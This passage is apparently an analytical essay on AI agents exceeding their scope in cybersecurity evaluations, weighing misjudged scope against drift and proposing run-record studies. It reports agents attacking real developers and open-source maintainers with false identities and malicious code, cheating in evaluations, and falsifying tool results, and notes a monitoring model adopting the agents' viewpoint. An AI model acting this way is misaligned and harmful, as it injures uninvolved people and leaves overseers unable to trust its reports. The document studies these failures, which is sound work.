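Such conduct appears to have been rare. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% joined the message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. In AISI's July tests, 112 of the 122 runs stayed within scope. Anthropic found four incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, all in tests built by one outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. A search of Anthropic's other transcripts found no further case as severe. That search included Claude's review of 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

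These figures suggest that agents rarely cause serious trouble, but they don't show that agents break down. A run that stays within scope may have succeeded, got stuck or stopped early. The optimist reply depends on what agents do after they leave their instructions, and in these incidents they often did hours or days of organised work. But the incidents don't show how common this is, because an agent that leaves its instructions and promptly gets stuck is unlikely to set off a security alarm.

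The test conditions also matter. All these cybersecurity tasks asked for some kind of attack, so the agents didn't have to come up with the idea. Some of the tasks were impossible or seemed so. An office assistant that can't finish a spreadsheet has much less reason to think of breaking into a server. The tests also ran without filters, but this supports the optimist reply less. Filters can stop a harmful action, which makes the publicly available models safer, but switching them off doesn't make an agent able to plan for days or inclined to ignore a limit.

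Misjudged scope explains part of what happened. Mythos 5 concluded in its reasoning that GitHub was probably real, yet seems to have treated the programmers there as part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI is uncertain how far the agent understood that it was acting against real people. Better information would help an agent that made this mistake more than a different goal would. Misjudged scope doesn't explain the Hugging Face agents' attack, because they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of scope. It only partly explains Astra's attacks, because the clearer instructions didn't entirely stop them.

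An agent that misjudges its scope can do the same harm as one that knowingly exceeds it. The maintainer in the Mythos 5 case faced the same false identities and malicious code whether or not the agent thought he was real. But the two kinds of violation need different remedies. Clearer instructions and solvable tasks should prevent many violations by agents that misunderstand their limits, and AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved as intended. Stopping an agent that knowingly ignores a limit requires a barrier that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

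### Whether stronger models do it more

The opposing reading relies on the increase from model to model in the September results. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally did, and GPT-6 Astra did in more than a quarter of runs. In July, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It warned that more capable models could find unforeseen ways to cheat or try harder to hide what they do.

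By contrast, Astra never went beyond its authority in OpenAI's own test, built after the Hugging Face attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol often did. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the accompanying technical document included them.

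Both sets of results can be correct, because OpenAI was looking for a kind of failure it already knew about, while AISI's test gave Astra a different opportunity. Neither test alone is enough to tell whether agents in general are becoming less likely to leave their instructions.

The September percentages also mix willingness with skill, since they count completed attacks. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs. If one succeeds in 97% of its attempts and the other in 21%, they will complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, which is close to the reported figures. In this example the stronger model is more skilled but no more inclined to break its instructions. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the older models. But a gap due to skill would give little reason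 for optimism, because the counter-claim predicts such a gap when agents become more reliable and their tendency to go off course stays the same.

### The run records that would settle it

To choose between these readings, researchers would need the records of every run on a task, including the uneventful ones. For each run, they would mark the first action outside the instructions and note how much work the agent had already done. If agents leave their instructions mostly at the start, they are choosing forbidden means, but if the chance of leaving rises during the run, drift is more likely. Researchers would have to compare runs of the same task, because mixing possible and impossible tasks could hide the pattern, as it can in METR's success curves.

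A rising rate would not show whether the agent had forgotten a limit or decided to ignore it. To find out, researchers could copy a run just before the first violation, restate the instructions in half of the copies, and let them all continue. If the reminder prevents most violations, the agent had probably forgotten the limit. They would need many copies because a single replay may not repeat the original behavior, as OpenAI noted when it tested its new monitor.

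The records should also show what happened after the violation and why the run ended. If agents that have left their instructions make many more mistakes and soon get stuck, the optimist is right about them, even if a few do serious damage first. The third premise fails for these models if they break down no more often than agents still following instructions. Counting attempts separately from completed attacks would show whether a stronger model was more willing to attack or only more skilful.

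Researchers can answer only some of these questions from the Hugging Face transcripts. The transcripts cover agents that used the message board, so researchers can't compare those agents with the tens of thousands that OpenAI started. Many transcripts end at the same moment for an unknown reason, so no one can tell how much longer those agents would have kept working. About 7% contain tool results that the agents falsified, apparently as small experiments. There was also so much text that Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

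Finding the cause would require training records as well. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to examine how an agent's reasoning changed during an incident and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct. AISI's July tests may be an easier place to start, because AISI has already reviewed all 122 runs. Sorting the runs that went wrong into recoveries, breakdowns and effective unsanctioned work would give a count that none of the published studies provides.
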